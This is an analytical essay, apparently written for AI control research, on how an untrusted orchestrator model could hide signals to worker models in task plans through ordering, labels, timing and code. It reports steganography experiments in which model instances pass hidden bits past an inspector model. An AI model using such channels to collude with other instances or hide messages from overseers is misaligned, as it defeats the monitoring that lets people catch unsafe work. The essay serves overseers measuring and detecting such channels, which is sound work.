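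Again, each worker sees only part of the order. Worker 1 has O1 and C2, so it learns at most 1 bit from the order of its own work. The same is true of Workers 2 and 3, which also have one subtask from each chain. The dependencies allow only five of the eight combinations of what the three workers could see. If C2 comes before O1, for instance, then C1 must come before O3. Together, the workers can therefore distinguish only five cases among the 20 orders, which is 2.3 bits. A worker with two subtasks from the same chain would learn nothing from their order.

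That count ignores the shared codebase, where worker 1 can see how many customers subtasks are finished when it starts O1, and how many orders subtasks are finished when it starts C2. The dependencies allow eight combinations of these two counts, so worker 1 can learn up to 3 bits about the order of the subtasks instead of 1. An overseer who counts only what appears in the assignment will miss the other two bits.

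The assignment and the order together give 90 × 20 = 1,800 plans, or 10.8 bits. The overseer can count cases to find how much one worker could learn if it sees its two subtasks and their order but ignores the code. Six of the 15 possible pairs come from a single chain and have one possible order each. The other nine mix the chains and have two possible orders each, which gives 24 cases in total, or 4.6 bits.

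The orchestrator may also have some freedom over where to divide the work. A chain of three steps has two boundaries, each of which the orchestrator could keep or remove, so there are four ways to divide one chain and 16 ways to divide both, or 4 bits. Those bits are mostly theoretical, because different divisions are rarely equally good. Merging O2 with O3, for example, would have a worker test its own code, which many companies would object to.

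### Naming

A worker has to understand each subtask's label, but several labels would usually work. Suppose an engineer would accept "rewrite", "port", "convert" or "migrate" for any of the six subtasks. Each label then carries up to 2 bits, so a worker with two subtasks receives up to 4 bits and the whole plan carries up to 12. The choice of labels can therefore carry more information than the assignment and order of the subtasks combined.

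The capacity of free text is much harder to bound. There are more than 200 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, or 37.6 bits per label, but nearly all of them would look like gibberish in a plan. The realistic figure is between 2 and 37.6 bits, depending on what the overseer would let through. Some agents have already used directory names as messages. Descriptions can carry even more, since ten optional phrases that the orchestrator can include or omit would alone add 10 bits.

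*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that restricts what agents can do, lists the choice among legitimate summaries, phrasings and orderings as one of the covert channels that remain. It also lists the length of an output and whether an agent makes a call at all. Both have counterparts in a plan, since a description can be long or short and the orchestrator can add or omit an optional seventh subtask, such as updating the documentation. *AgenticOS* considers it impossible to eliminate such channels completely, so it aims to make them slow enough to model and monitor.

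Older computer security research offers methods for measuring covert channels, but they don't work very well for channels hidden in wording. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) traces these methods to the era of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a US government standard for secure systems. It keeps the principle that a claim about a covert channel must give its capacity as a number. But because a language model is opaque and unpredictable and writes open-ended text, the paper proposes putting a monitor on the agent's output and measuring how much a set of adversarial programs can get past it. This test doesn't establish an upper limit, since a better program might get more through.

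### Timing

In a timing channel, the sender varies when something happens and the receiver measures the timing. The classical methods suit these channels better, because a start time is a number and the overseer can estimate how precisely a worker can read it.

Suppose the orchestrator can delay a subtask by up to $D$ seconds without any cost, and the software adds a random delay that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $r$ seconds. The worker sees a start time somewhere in a span of $D+r$ seconds and can't resolve differences much smaller than $r$. The information it gets from one start is at most

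$$\log_2\left(\frac{D+r}{r}\right)$$

With a minute of slack and 5 seconds of random delay, the ceiling is $\log_2 13$, or about 3.7 bits. Raising the random delay to a minute lowers the ceiling to 1 bit. *AgenticOS* similarly makes timing coarser by grouping external requests into fixed time windows.

In the migration, the biggest source of noise is variation in how long the work takes. The company runs one subtask at a time, so each start depends on when the previous subtask finished. If subtask times are spread evenly over a ten-minute range, a deliberate pause of up to a minute conveys at most 0.14 bits, because the worker can't distinguish it from slow work. The overseer shouldn't rely on this too much, though, because a worker that can see when the last files changed knows roughly when the previous subtask finished, which removes most of the noise.

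Delays also use up time, so the classical measure for repeated signals is bits per second or per minute. Say the orchestrator starts workers all day, and each gap between starts can be one minute or two. A sequence that fills $t$ minutes ends with either a one-minute gap or a two-minute gap, so the number of sequences is

$$N(t)=N(t-1)+N(t-2)$$

For large $t$ this number grows by a factor of about 1.618 per minute, so a plan can carry about $\log_2 1.618 \approx 0.69$ bits per minute. An eight-hour day could carry about 330 bits, but only to a receiver that saw every start. A worker that sees two starts gets a tiny fraction of that.

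The orchestrator's control over timing depends on the product and the mode. A saved workflow in Claude Code can't read the clock, so it can time a worker's start only indirectly, for example by putting other work first. When Claude starts workers one at a time during a conversation, it decides when to start each one, and by default they run in the background.

### Why the real amounts are lower

A single choice in a plan can carry at most log₂ N bits, where N is the number of options the worker can distinguish. It reaches that limit only if the worker never misreads the choice and the orchestrator uses every option equally often.

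Misreading reduces the information a plan can carry. If a worker misreads the order of its two subtasks 10% of the time, the capacity of that choice drops from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. At 50%, it is zero. It is also zero if the orchestrator and worker have no shared understanding of what each order means, even if the worker sees the order perfectly.

Uneven use of the options reduces the amount further. The measure here is entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a choice before seeing it:

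$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. As Wittur (2018), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, explains, entropy is highest when all the outcomes are equally likely, and only then does it equal the logarithm of their number. Suppose an honest orchestrator would finish the orders chain before starting the customers chain 81% of the time and use each of the other 19 orders 1% of the time. The entropy of its choice is 1.5 bits, although 20 orders would allow 4.3.

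*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts an identifying mark in an agent's planning decisions so that others can trace where the agent came from. It models each decision as a draw from a probability distribution over the acceptable next steps, and it requires the mark to leave that distribution unchanged. A decision can therefore carry more of the mark when the probabilities are spread more evenly, and almost none when the agent nearly always takes the same next step.

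A misbehaving orchestrator doesn't have to stay within that limit. It could use all 20 orderings equally often and convey the full 4.3 bits, but it would then finish the orders chain first in 5% of plans instead of 81%. An overseer who has kept the earlier plans could notice this after a few dozen runs. The ordering can therefore carry at most 4.3 bits, or at most 1.5 bits if the signal doesn't change how often each ordering appears.

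### Signalling through useful work

All these counts are for equally good plans. An orchestrator could also signal by choosing a worse plan, but its performance would suffer. Bidding in the card game bridge involves a similar tradeoff. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, point out that a player who opens with a bid of one club may not want to win the contract, and may only be telling a partner that no suit dominates the hand. But the bid still counts, which limits how freely players can use it to communicate. Cuff and Zhao also ask how much two trading programs that want to collude could tell each other through the timing of their trades without hurting their profits. An overseer has much the same question about how much an orchestrator could tell its workers through its plans without hurting performance.

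*Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernández and Neyman, 2006) develops the theory for a repeated game in which two players share the same payoff. The payoff depends on both players' moves and on a changing state of the world. One player, the forecaster, knows all the future states, while the other sees only what has already happened. In earlier models of this kind, the informed player could signal without affecting the payoff, but here the forecaster can signal only through its moves, which do affect it. According to Wittur's summary of the main result, the uninformed player can't use more information than the forecaster sends.

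Gossner and colleagues assumed that the uninformed player sees the forecaster's moves perfectly. Larrousse, Lasaulce and Bloch (2015), in *Coordination in Distributed Networks via Coded Actions with Application to Power Control*, extended the theory to players who see them imperfectly. Their example is a pair of radio transmitters, one of which can learn about the state of the radio channel from the power levels the other uses. They proved that any pattern of behaviour the two agents can sustain must satisfy

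$$I(X_0;X_2)\leq I(X_1;Y\mid X_0,X_2)$$

Here $X_0$ is the state, such as whether anyone will review the code this week. $X_1$ is the orchestrator's action, the plan it chooses. $Y$ is what the worker observes of that plan, and $X_2$ is what the worker does.

The left side measures how closely the worker's behaviour follows the state. It is zero if the worker skips security checks equally often whether or not there will be a review. The right side measures how much the worker's observation reveals about the orchestrator's choice to someone who already knows the state and the worker's action. This excludes any part of the choice that those two explain, including whatever the task requires in those circumstances. The orchestrator can use the remaining variation to signal, but only the part the worker observes counts.

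The right side is zero if the state and the worker's action leave only one possible plan, or if the worker sees nothing of the orchestrator's choice. If the worker sees the choice perfectly, then $Y=X_1$ and the right side becomes $H(X_1\mid X_0,X_2)$, the entropy of the orchestrator's choice given the state and the worker's action.

If the orchestrator can put worker 1's two subtasks in either order and the worker sees the order clearly, the order can carry up to 1 bit per migration. The orchestrator wants to convey whether the company is skipping its review. If the company skips it one week in ten, that fact has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the order of the two subtasks has more than enough capacity in this example.

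### The matching game

The trade-off in signalling is easiest to see in a small game from *Online Matching Pennies* (2003), a discussion paper that preceded the article by Gossner and colleagues. Somebody tosses a fair coin repeatedly. Before each toss, Alice and Bob simultaneously guess the result, and they score a point only if both are right. Alice knows the whole sequence in advance. Bob knows none of it, but after each toss he sees the result and Alice's guess. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk once the game starts.

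If Alice always guesses correctly, Bob learns nothing about future tosses from her guesses. He is right half the time, so they score 0.5 points per toss. To do better, Alice has to make some wrong guesses on purpose.

*Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes a simple strategy in which Alice uses every other guess to tell Bob the result of a toss two or three steps ahead. They always win the toss she has told him about. On the toss where she uses her guess to signal, they are both right a quarter of the time, so their average win rate is (1 + ¼)/2 = 0.625. Grouping the tosses in threes raises that rate to 0.708.

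The information constraint gives the best possible score. Bob sees Alice's guesses perfectly, so the constraint is $I(X_0;X_2)\leq H(X_1\mid X_0,X_2)$, where $X_0$ is the coin, $X_1$ is Alice's guess and $X_2$ is Bob's. Since $I(X_0;X_2)=H(X_0)-H(X_0\mid X_2)$, it can also take the form

$$H(X_0)\leq H(X_0,X_1\mid X_2)$$

The left side is 1 bit, because the coin is fair. For the right side, fix Bob's guess. The coin and Alice's guess can then combine in four ways, and the team wins in only one of them, when both match Bob's guess. Let $x$ be the probability of winning. The entropy is largest when the remaining probability, $1-x$, is spread equally over the three losing combinations, and it is then $H(x)+(1-x)\log_2 3$, where $H(x)$ is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities $x$ and $1-x$. The highest score the constraint allows is the only solution of

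$$H(x)+(1-x)\log_2 3=1$$

At $x=0.81$ the first term is about 0.70 and the second about 0.30. Finch gives the solution as 0.8107. The players can get as close to this value as they like but can't exceed it.

At this optimum, Alice guesses wrong on about one toss in eight, although she knows every answer. In return, Bob also guesses wrong on about one toss in eight instead of one in two, because he gets 0.45 bits per toss about the coin. Cuff and Zhao found that the best score stays the same even if Bob never sees the coin and learns the score only at the end. A worker might likewise benefit from an orchestrator's signals without feedback on its results.

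Now suppose Alice can write each guess in either blue or black ink, with no effect on the score. Her choice of ink carries one extra bit per toss, which is enough to tell Bob the next result. Alice can guess correctly every time, and Bob can too after the first toss, so their average score approaches 1.

The orchestrator can change the order of O1 and C2 without making the migration any worse, so an overseer can't detect a signal sent through this kind of free choice by looking at results. Signals sent through choices that matter to the task lower performance, which gives an overseer who knows how well an honest orchestrator would do some chance of noticing them. Even these signals may escape notice if the quality of the work varies a lot from one run to the next.

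### How far the theory applies to orchestrators

The theorem describes averages over a very long series of decisions. It might approximately apply to an orchestrator that hands out similar work all year, but not to a company that moves one database. For a single migration, the overseer can use the counts above and the simpler rule that a worker's behaviour can't reveal more about a private fact than its assignment does.

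The theorem also assumes an agreed code. In the proof by Larrousse and colleagues, both agents receive the same codebooks before they begin. An orchestrator and a worker that starts fresh can't agree on a code beforehand. They are also unlikely to settle on the same code through a focal point, because the codes that approach the theoretical limit are long and random. They should therefore score below the 0.81 that perfectly prepared partners could achieve.

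The most restrictive assumption is that the informed agent knows future states. Larrousse, Lasaulce and Wigger (2015) proved in *Coordination in State-Dependent Distributed Networks* that if the informed agent knows only past and present states, communicating through its actions brings no benefit, and the other agent can ignore what it observes. Each state is independent of the last, and the uninformed agent has to act before it sees the informed agent's current move, so anything it learns about a state comes too late to use.

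The proof doesn't fit the migration, so an overseer can't rely on the orchestrator's inability to see the future. The absence of a review lasts all week, so a signal sent on Monday is still useful on Thursday, and a worker reads its assignment before doing the work. The orchestrator only has to know something that remains true long enough for the worker to use it. Larrousse, Lasaulce and Bloch note that their approach also applies when the state changes only between blocks of several stages.

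The gain from signalling also varies from task to task. In the matching game, signalling raises the score from 0.5 to 0.81. In the simulated radio network of Larrousse, Lasaulce and Wigger, knowing the future states and coding for them added much less, because the better-informed transmitter could already do fairly well by adapting its own power. All of this theory assumes that the two agents have the same payoff. If the worker doesn't share the orchestrator's aims, the limits on what the orchestrator could tell it still hold, but the worker would have less reason to act on what it learns.

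## Hidden signals in text and structured artifacts

To send information covertly through a plan, an orchestrator has to vary the plan in a way that the worker notices and the overseer doesn't. Steganography hides a message's existence by placing it inside something that looks ordinary, whereas encryption hides only the message's meaning.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard example comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who published it in 1984. Two accomplices in widely separated cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets his agents carry messages between them, but only if he can read each message in full and it seems innocent. The prisoners accept these terms because they have no other way to communicate, so they must hide their plans in messages that seem innocent to the warden.

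The warden also hopes to fool the prisoners with forged or altered messages, so the prisoners insist that each message include some proof of who wrote it. Simmons, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that they can hide the second conversation in this proof. Suppose a message has $r$ bits of proof in addition to its open text. The prisoners can use $l$ of those bits for hidden content. This doesn't change the open text, so the warden can't find the hidden content by reading that text more carefully. But it leaves only $r-l$ bits of proof, which weakens the protection against forgery. If $r$ is 20 and $l$ is 10, a forger who guesses the proof at random succeeds about once in a thousand tries instead of once in a million.

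An orchestrator's free choices resemble those $l$ bits, except that the order of O1 and C2 had no other purpose, so the orchestrator loses nothing by signalling with it.

### A statistical test for "ordinary"

Whether a message looks ordinary depends on who is looking. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, replaced this judgement with a statistical one. Let $P_C$ be the probability distribution of the messages an honest sender would send, and $P_S$ the distribution when the sender is hiding something. An observer who sees a message has to decide which of the two it came from. Cachin measures how far apart they are by their relative entropy:

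$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_q P_C(q)\log_2\frac{P_C(q)}{P_S(q)}$$

This value is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a system $\varepsilon$-secure if the value is at most $\varepsilon$, and perfectly secure if it is zero. "Secure" here means safe for the sender, so an overseer wants the value to be large.

Take again the orchestrator that honestly finishes the orders chain first in 81% of plans and uses each of the other 19 orders in 1%. If it starts using all 20 equally often to signal, the relative entropy is

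$$0.81\log_2\frac{0.81}{0.05}+0.19\log_2\frac{0.01}{0.05}\approx 2.8 \text{ bits}$$

This equals the difference between the 4.3 bits that 20 orders allow and the 1.5 bits of entropy in the honest choice. Each bit the orchestrator gains by evening out its choices therefore makes it easier to detect.

Cachin shows that when an observer sees independent messages and keeps its false-alarm rate fixed, its chance of missing the signal can shrink exponentially with the number of messages, at a rate set by the relative entropy. If the overseer raised an alarm whenever at most one of five plans finished the orders chain first, it would wrongly accuse an honest orchestrator 0.6% of the time and miss the signalling one 2.3% of the time. Five plans are enough only because the example gives the honest orchestrator's rates, which a real overseer would first need a longer record to estimate.

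If the orchestrator keeps the relative entropy at zero, no number of plans will expose it, but it can hide only 1.5 bits per plan instead of 4.3. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that the number of perfectly hidden bits per message can approach the entropy of the honest messages, which is the maximum. *Distributional Information Embedding* (2025) finds the same limit for marks hidden in a language model's text.

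Cachin's model also gives the sender and receiver a secret key, and the observer knows everything else. An orchestrator and a worker that starts fresh have no such key. They may share a model and therefore its tendencies, but the overseer can run that model too. If one instance can recognise a signal in a plan, another instance started by the overseer should also recognise it, although an untrusted model may not report it.

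The theory's weak point is its description of honest behaviour. A message of random bits is perfectly secure by Cachin's definition if honest messages are random bits too, but he points out that no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Honest behaviour also changes with circumstances, so Cachin lets both distributions depend on outside events that everyone knows about, such as the news or the weather. For example, an honest orchestrator might start with the customers chain because the orders team is busy that week, and an overseer who ignored that would mistake the change for a signal.

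### Plans and code compared with prose

An overseer can more easily describe honest behaviour for a plan than for a paragraph. Nobody can list all the acceptable ways to explain a subtask, but the migration can be done in exactly 20 orders, and the overseer could learn from a few hundred old plans how often the orchestrator uses each. Programs and configuration files are also somewhat constrained, because replacing a given symbol with most alternatives would break them.

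Watermarking code is steganography for a benign purpose. It hides a mark in the code that identifies the model that wrote it, and it faces the same shortage of free choices. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) gives the example of a method that favours certain tokens and may favour a full stop where the programming language doesn't allow one. The paper's own method marks only tokens that the grammar permits. Some earlier methods skip every token where the model has little choice.

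Reviewers pay much less attention to the free choices that remain in a structured artifact than to choices of wording. A strange adjective in a memo makes a reader pause, but few reviewers would ask why one setting in a configuration file comes before another. If ten settings work in any order, there are about 3.6 million ways to arrange them, so their order can carry about 21.8 bits.

Measurements on real code suggest that the total is substantial. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) had two models write Python solutions to 250 programming problems. GPT-4.1's solutions had room for 92.1 bits on average, and Llama-4-Maverick's had room for 51.7. They differed mostly because GPT-4.1 wrote longer programs. Every solution had room for at least 32 bits, about three times the 10.8 bits in the migration's assignment and order. The watermark itself is much shorter than the average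 capacity because it repeats each bit in several places to survive editing.

In the migration, worker 3 reads the tables that worker 1 wrote for O1. The capacity of code to carry hidden signals therefore matters most between workers, which wouldn't need the orchestrator to exchange them.

Less is known about hidden signals in plans. *LoRo-Mark* (2026) divides existing agent watermarks into those in the agent's planning, actions and memory. AgentMark, a planning watermark by Huang and colleagues, is the closest to an orchestrator's situation. They tested it on simulated physical tasks, tool use and social settings, and report that it did not make the agent worse at its job and that they could recover identifiers of several bits from incomplete logs. But their decoder uses a secret key, the context of every decision and the probabilities the agent gave to each option, none of which a worker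 has.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a worker can read a signal hidden in an orchestrator's real plan. The closest evidence on whether one model instance can pick up another's hidden signal comes from a word game.

### One bit between two isolated instances

Alexander Shirnin and Aleksey Kudelya designed the game used in *For Your Eyes Only*. One instance of a model, the sender, gets two words, learns which is the target, and writes a description of each. A second instance of the same model, the receiver, sees the words and descriptions but nothing else from the sender, and has to name the target. Both know the rules, but they have no agreed code and no special training. The sender therefore has to convey one bit through text that appears to just describe the two words.

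Every pair of words is played twice, with the target switched, and counts as a success only if the receiver is right both times. This keeps a model's habits from inflating the score. A receiver that always named the first word would be right in half of the games but would score zero, because it would get one game wrong in every pair. A receiver that guessed at random would be right both times in ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs.

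The 300 word pairs came from collections that people had rated for psychological research. A hundred were near-synonyms such as "creator" and "maker", a hundred were abstract and a hundred were concrete. Shirnin and Kudelya tested seven models from Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI under two sets of instructions. In the free condition, the sender could write anything. In the constrained condition, it learned that another model, which knew nothing about the game, would read its descriptions and flag any obvious signal.

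That other model, the inspector, was GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. It flagged descriptions that named the target, gave the reader instructions or included a phrase whose obvious and only purpose was to point to the answer. The researchers checked 100 of its decisions by hand and found them consistent with those criteria. A third score, "filtered", counts every flagged game as a failure. These are the percentages of pairs in which the receiver was right both times:

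| Model | Free | Constrained | Filtered |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.00 | 96.33 | 91.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67 | 65.00 | 64.00 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 96.33 | 53.67 | 38.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.67 | 39.00 | 36.67 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.67 | 39.00 | 36.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.33 | 24.00 | 23.33 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.00 | 8.67 | 4.67 |
| Random guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |

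The free scores are a poor measure of steganography, because many senders simply wrote which word was the target. When they had to conceal the signal, most models did far worse, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well as before. The kind of word made little difference for most models, which suggests that success depended more on the model than on the word.

Some of the low scores reflect a token limit rather than the ability to signal. Each sender had 2,500 tokens for its reasoning and descriptions together, and a game counted as a failure if the sender ran out. DeepSeek V4 Pro often used all its tokens reconsidering how to hide its signal and never finished. Such failures can put a model's score below random guessing, and a higher limit might raise some of the scores.

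The differences are even larger when measured as information. If the receiver is equally likely to be right in both games of a pair, and the two results are independent, Gemini 3.1 Pro's constrained score corresponds to being right 98% of the time, so one pair of descriptions carries about 0.87 bits. GPT-oss-120B's score corresponds to being right 73% of the time, or only 0.16 bits, so it would have to repeat a message several times to be as reliable as Gemini.

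The inspector is a weak stand-in for an overseer because it is a small model that judges each pair of descriptions as a casual reader would, with no record of what an honest sender would have written. A filtered score of 91.67% therefore shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro's signals usually got past a naive reader, but not that they would pass Cachin's test, which compares the text with honest text. Shirnin and Kudelya say that the filtered score is not a definitive measure of concealment.

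### When the receiver is a different model

The researchers also paired up three of the models. They used 30 word pairs, chosen because all three models had already succeeded on them with and without the need for concealment. A model's score with itself is therefore 100% by construction, and the other scores are probably higher than they would be on all 300 pairs. These are the filtered scores:

| Receiver | Gemini 3.1 Pro sends | GPT-oss-120B sends | Qwen 3.6 Plus sends |
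| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 70% | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53% | 67% | 100% |

Signals were always less reliable between two different models than between instances of the same model, but they often got through. Thirty pairs are too few for precise comparisons. The score of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 58%, so GPT-oss-120B may not have decoded Qwen's signals at all. The 83% score is harder to attribute to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best receiver of other models' signals, which is a reason for caution about using workers from another company as a safeguard.

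In another test on the same 30 pairs, the sender was instructed to make the receiver choose the wrong word. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on every pair under the constrained instructions, and the inspector flagged none of its descriptions. The receiver was still trying to choose the right word, so a sender can steer a receiver towards an outcome the receiver isn't trying to reach.

### Receivers who knew there was a signal

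In all these games, the receiver knew that the descriptions contained a hint with two possible meanings and that its only job was to find it. A worker on the migration knows none of this and may have a dozen features to choose from, such as the order of its subtasks or the wording of a label, with no reason to think that any of them means anything. Even if it guessed that the order was a signal, it wouldn't know whether the signal was about the review, the tests or something else. Shirnin and Kudelya warn that their results aren't evidence of similar behaviour in ordinary code generation or autonomous agents, where nobody gives the models a goal of coordinating.

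Experiments with numbers provide some evidence about receivers without such instructions. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (January 2026) had two instances of GPT-4o play simple games in which each chose whether to cooperate. Cooperating was always the better choice in one game and always the worse choice in another. In the other two, the better choice depended on what the partner did. Before choosing, each instance sent ten numbers of up to three digits. In one version, the researchers told the instances that the numbers were a message to the other player but didn't give the numbers a meaning. In another, they asked only for random numbers, and in a third, the software supplied truly random ones.

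The intended messages had a clear structure. In single-round games, their entropy was between 0.39 and 0.54 on a scale where 1 means completely random, compared with about 0.96 for the numbers that GPT-4o meant to be random and 0.98 for truly random ones. GPT-4o mostly reused numbers from the game's reward table, which may have acted as focal points. In the game where cooperating was always the better choice, 65% of all the numbers were 5, the reward each player got if both cooperated.

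The effect on play was much weaker. In ten-round games, Buscemi and colleagues correlated the rise and fall of cooperation under each kind of message with the pattern when players could write English. The correlation was 0.49 with intended number messages and 0.44 with no messages, so most of the similarity came from the game itself.

An expanded version from October 2026, with the same main title, adds models from Mistral, Anthropic and DeepSeek and asks whether the receivers' choices depended on the numbers they saw. Buscemi and colleagues ran a separate test for each combination of model, game and pair of personalities. For single-round games, these are the numbers of tests with a statistically significant link:

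| Source of the numbers | Tests with a significant link | Expected by chance |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Model, as a message | 21 of 60 | 3 |
| Model, asked for random numbers | 23 of 57 | 3 |
| Random number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 |

Receivers reacted to another instance's numbers about as often whether or not anyone had asked for a message. One model's arbitrary output can therefore influence another's decision without an instruction to signal. This result is the best available reason to think that an unprepared worker might respond to a feature of its plan.

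However, models can respond to each other's output without sharing a code. In one game where the partner's choice mattered, a cooperative and a selfish instance of GPT-4o exchanged the same numbers in 18 of 50 runs, more often than any other exchange. The cooperative instance cooperated in only nine of those 18 runs. The players also had a good reason to study each other's output, because their reward depended on each other's choices. A worker can rewrite code successfully without guessing what the orchestrator will do next.

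Buscemi and colleagues recommend that monitors look for structure in the messages, because all four models' messages had it, while the effects on behaviour varied from model to model. This works for numbers that should be random, but plans have structure even when the orchestrator is honest. An honest orchestrator's choices may even be more regular than a signalling one's. For example, the honest orchestrator finishes the orders chain first 81% of the time. An overseer of plans should therefore look for choices that are either more or less regular than the orchestrator's own honest ones, as Cachin's criterion implies.

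A company could directly measure how much hidden information its orchestrator can pass to a worker through a plan. It could give the orchestrator a random bit, ask it to convey the bit through the free choices in a harmless plan, and then ask the worker to guess the bit. About 200 runs would usually be enough to detect a worker that guessed correctly 60% of the time, which corresponds to only 0.03 bits per plan. A more informative version would not tell the worker about the signal and would check whether its results differed depending on the bit. If workers could read the signal when told about it but showed no reaction otherwise, that would suggest that the plan can carry hidden information but an ordinary worker is unlikely to use it.

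### Subliminal learning needs training

People sometimes cite subliminal learning as evidence that one model can influence another through data that looks meaningless. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and it shares only a name with Simmons's subliminal channel. In their main experiment, as *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes it, a prompt tells a "teacher" model to love owls, and the teacher then writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove anything that refers to the trait and train a "student" model on the remaining numbers. The student comes to prefer owls too.

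*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that students only sometimes inherit the trait, although Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within the responses or paraphrasing the data removes the effect, so it seems to depend on fine statistical detail and not on what the numbers mean. *Steering Vector Distillation* explains the transfer as a shift in the student's internal activity. The prompt about owls pushes the teacher's activity in a certain direction, and training on the teacher's output pushes the student's activity in a similar one.

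Researchers disagree about which models can affect each other. Cloud and colleagues found little transmission between models that started from different initial parameters, and several later explanations treat a shared starting point as essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) varied the starting parameters, training data, size and architecture separately and found that the teacher and student didn't need to share any of them. The effect also appeared without low-rank adapters (LoRA), the low-compute training method identified as the cause in the title of the "artifact" paper. If these results hold up, using a different model for the student is a weaker safeguard than it seemed.

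Whichever explanation is right, the student changes because training changes its parameters. Reading a plan doesn't change a worker's parameters, so the orchestrator can't use subliminal learning to signal that nobody will review the code this week. Subliminal learning could matter later if the company trains its next worker model on plans and code from earlier runs. A trait of the untrusted orchestrator might then pass to the new workers through data that contains no visible trace of it, and checking that data for suspicious content would not be enough to prevent the transfer.

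## Why a very small signal can matter

The assignment and order in the migration's plan can carry 10.8 bits. An overseer could try to reduce this, but whether that would make the shop safer depends on how a signal's size relates to the damage it can do. Computer security has dealt with a version of this problem since the early 1970s.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and doesn't want the program's owner to learn the data. Lampson called preventing such a leak the confinement problem. If the program does its job badly, the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

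A service could leak data by writing it to a file its owner can read, or by varying its load on the computer so that another program can detect the slowdown. It could also hide data in the exact amount of a bill, since the owner needs a copy. The bill is the method closest to an orchestrator's plan. Restricting the form of bills can reduce the hidden information to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel because the system needs it, and by that definition a plan is a legitimate channel too. He kept the term "covert channel" for things like system load that nobody intended to carry information.

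Lampson's remedy for both kinds of channel is masking, which lets the customer determine everything the service puts into the channel. For example, the customer can work out the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept it or refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system must also hold the service to the customer's specification, even if that slows the service down. If this is too demanding and the customer can accept some leakage, Lampson suggests the less demanding alternative of limiting the covert channel's capacity.

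The US Department of Defense later set numerical thresholds for that alternative. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (1985), treats slower channels as a smaller threat. It accepts channels under 1 bit per second in most settings and calls anything over 100 bits per second "high", because many terminals ran at about that speed. If the migration takes an hour, its 10.8 bits come to 0.003 bits per second, far below the 1 bit per second limit.

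### From few bits to a lot of harm

In June 2026 Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford argued in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a low number of bits stops being reassuring once the sender and receiver can reason strategically. His argument goes as follows:

1. Some capacity remains in any useful system. Nobody has a complete specification to check a trained model against, and many of its possible outputs are equally good.
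2. The sender and receiver share a sense of which fact matters most.
3. They spend the remaining capacity on that fact. Since both already know which fact it is, the channel only has to carry the answer, and one bit may be enough.
4. A limit on bits is therefore not a limit on harm.

An ordinary program might leak any part of a customer's record, but a strategic sender would choose the part that does the most damage, such as the credit score.

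Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is just data compression with a codebook that the parties happen to share, and he doesn't claim a new theory of communication. Classical confinement already allows for any code the sender might use. He argues that it leaves out the possibility that the sender chooses what to compress according to the harm it will cause.

On his account, an overseer can still infer little harm from little leakage if at least one of these conditions holds:

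- The sender isn't strategic.
- The parties have too little in common to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The overseer of the migration can't rely on any of them. The orchestrator is untrusted, so it may be strategic, and it has a lot in common with workers that run on the same model. The harmful fact is whether anyone will review the code this week, and the orchestrator could convey it as "proceed" or "do not". If the company skips one review in ten, that fact has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The order of worker 1's two subtasks can carry twice as much, and the plan's assignment and order together can carry 23 times as much.

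Even the capacity condition offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose worker 1 misreads the order of its subtasks 15% of the time. That reduces the capacity of the order to 0.39 bits, so the condition holds if the orchestrator has no other way to signal. But when worker 1 reads "proceed", the probability that there is no review is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.85}{0.1\times 0.85+0.9\times 0.15}\approx 0.39$$

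Without the signal, the probability was 0.1. A worker that would accept a three-in-five chance of being caught would go ahead. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt gives a safer standard, saying that limiting harm would require a channel that carries almost no information about the harmful fact.

### What one bit is worth

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines maximal leakage, a measure of how much a leak can improve an adversary's chance of guessing any property of a secret. A leak of $\ell$ bits multiplies that chance by at most $2^{\ell}$, so one bit can at most double it. Doubling the chance of guessing a 64-bit encryption key makes no practical difference, but for an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, one bit can raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 100%.

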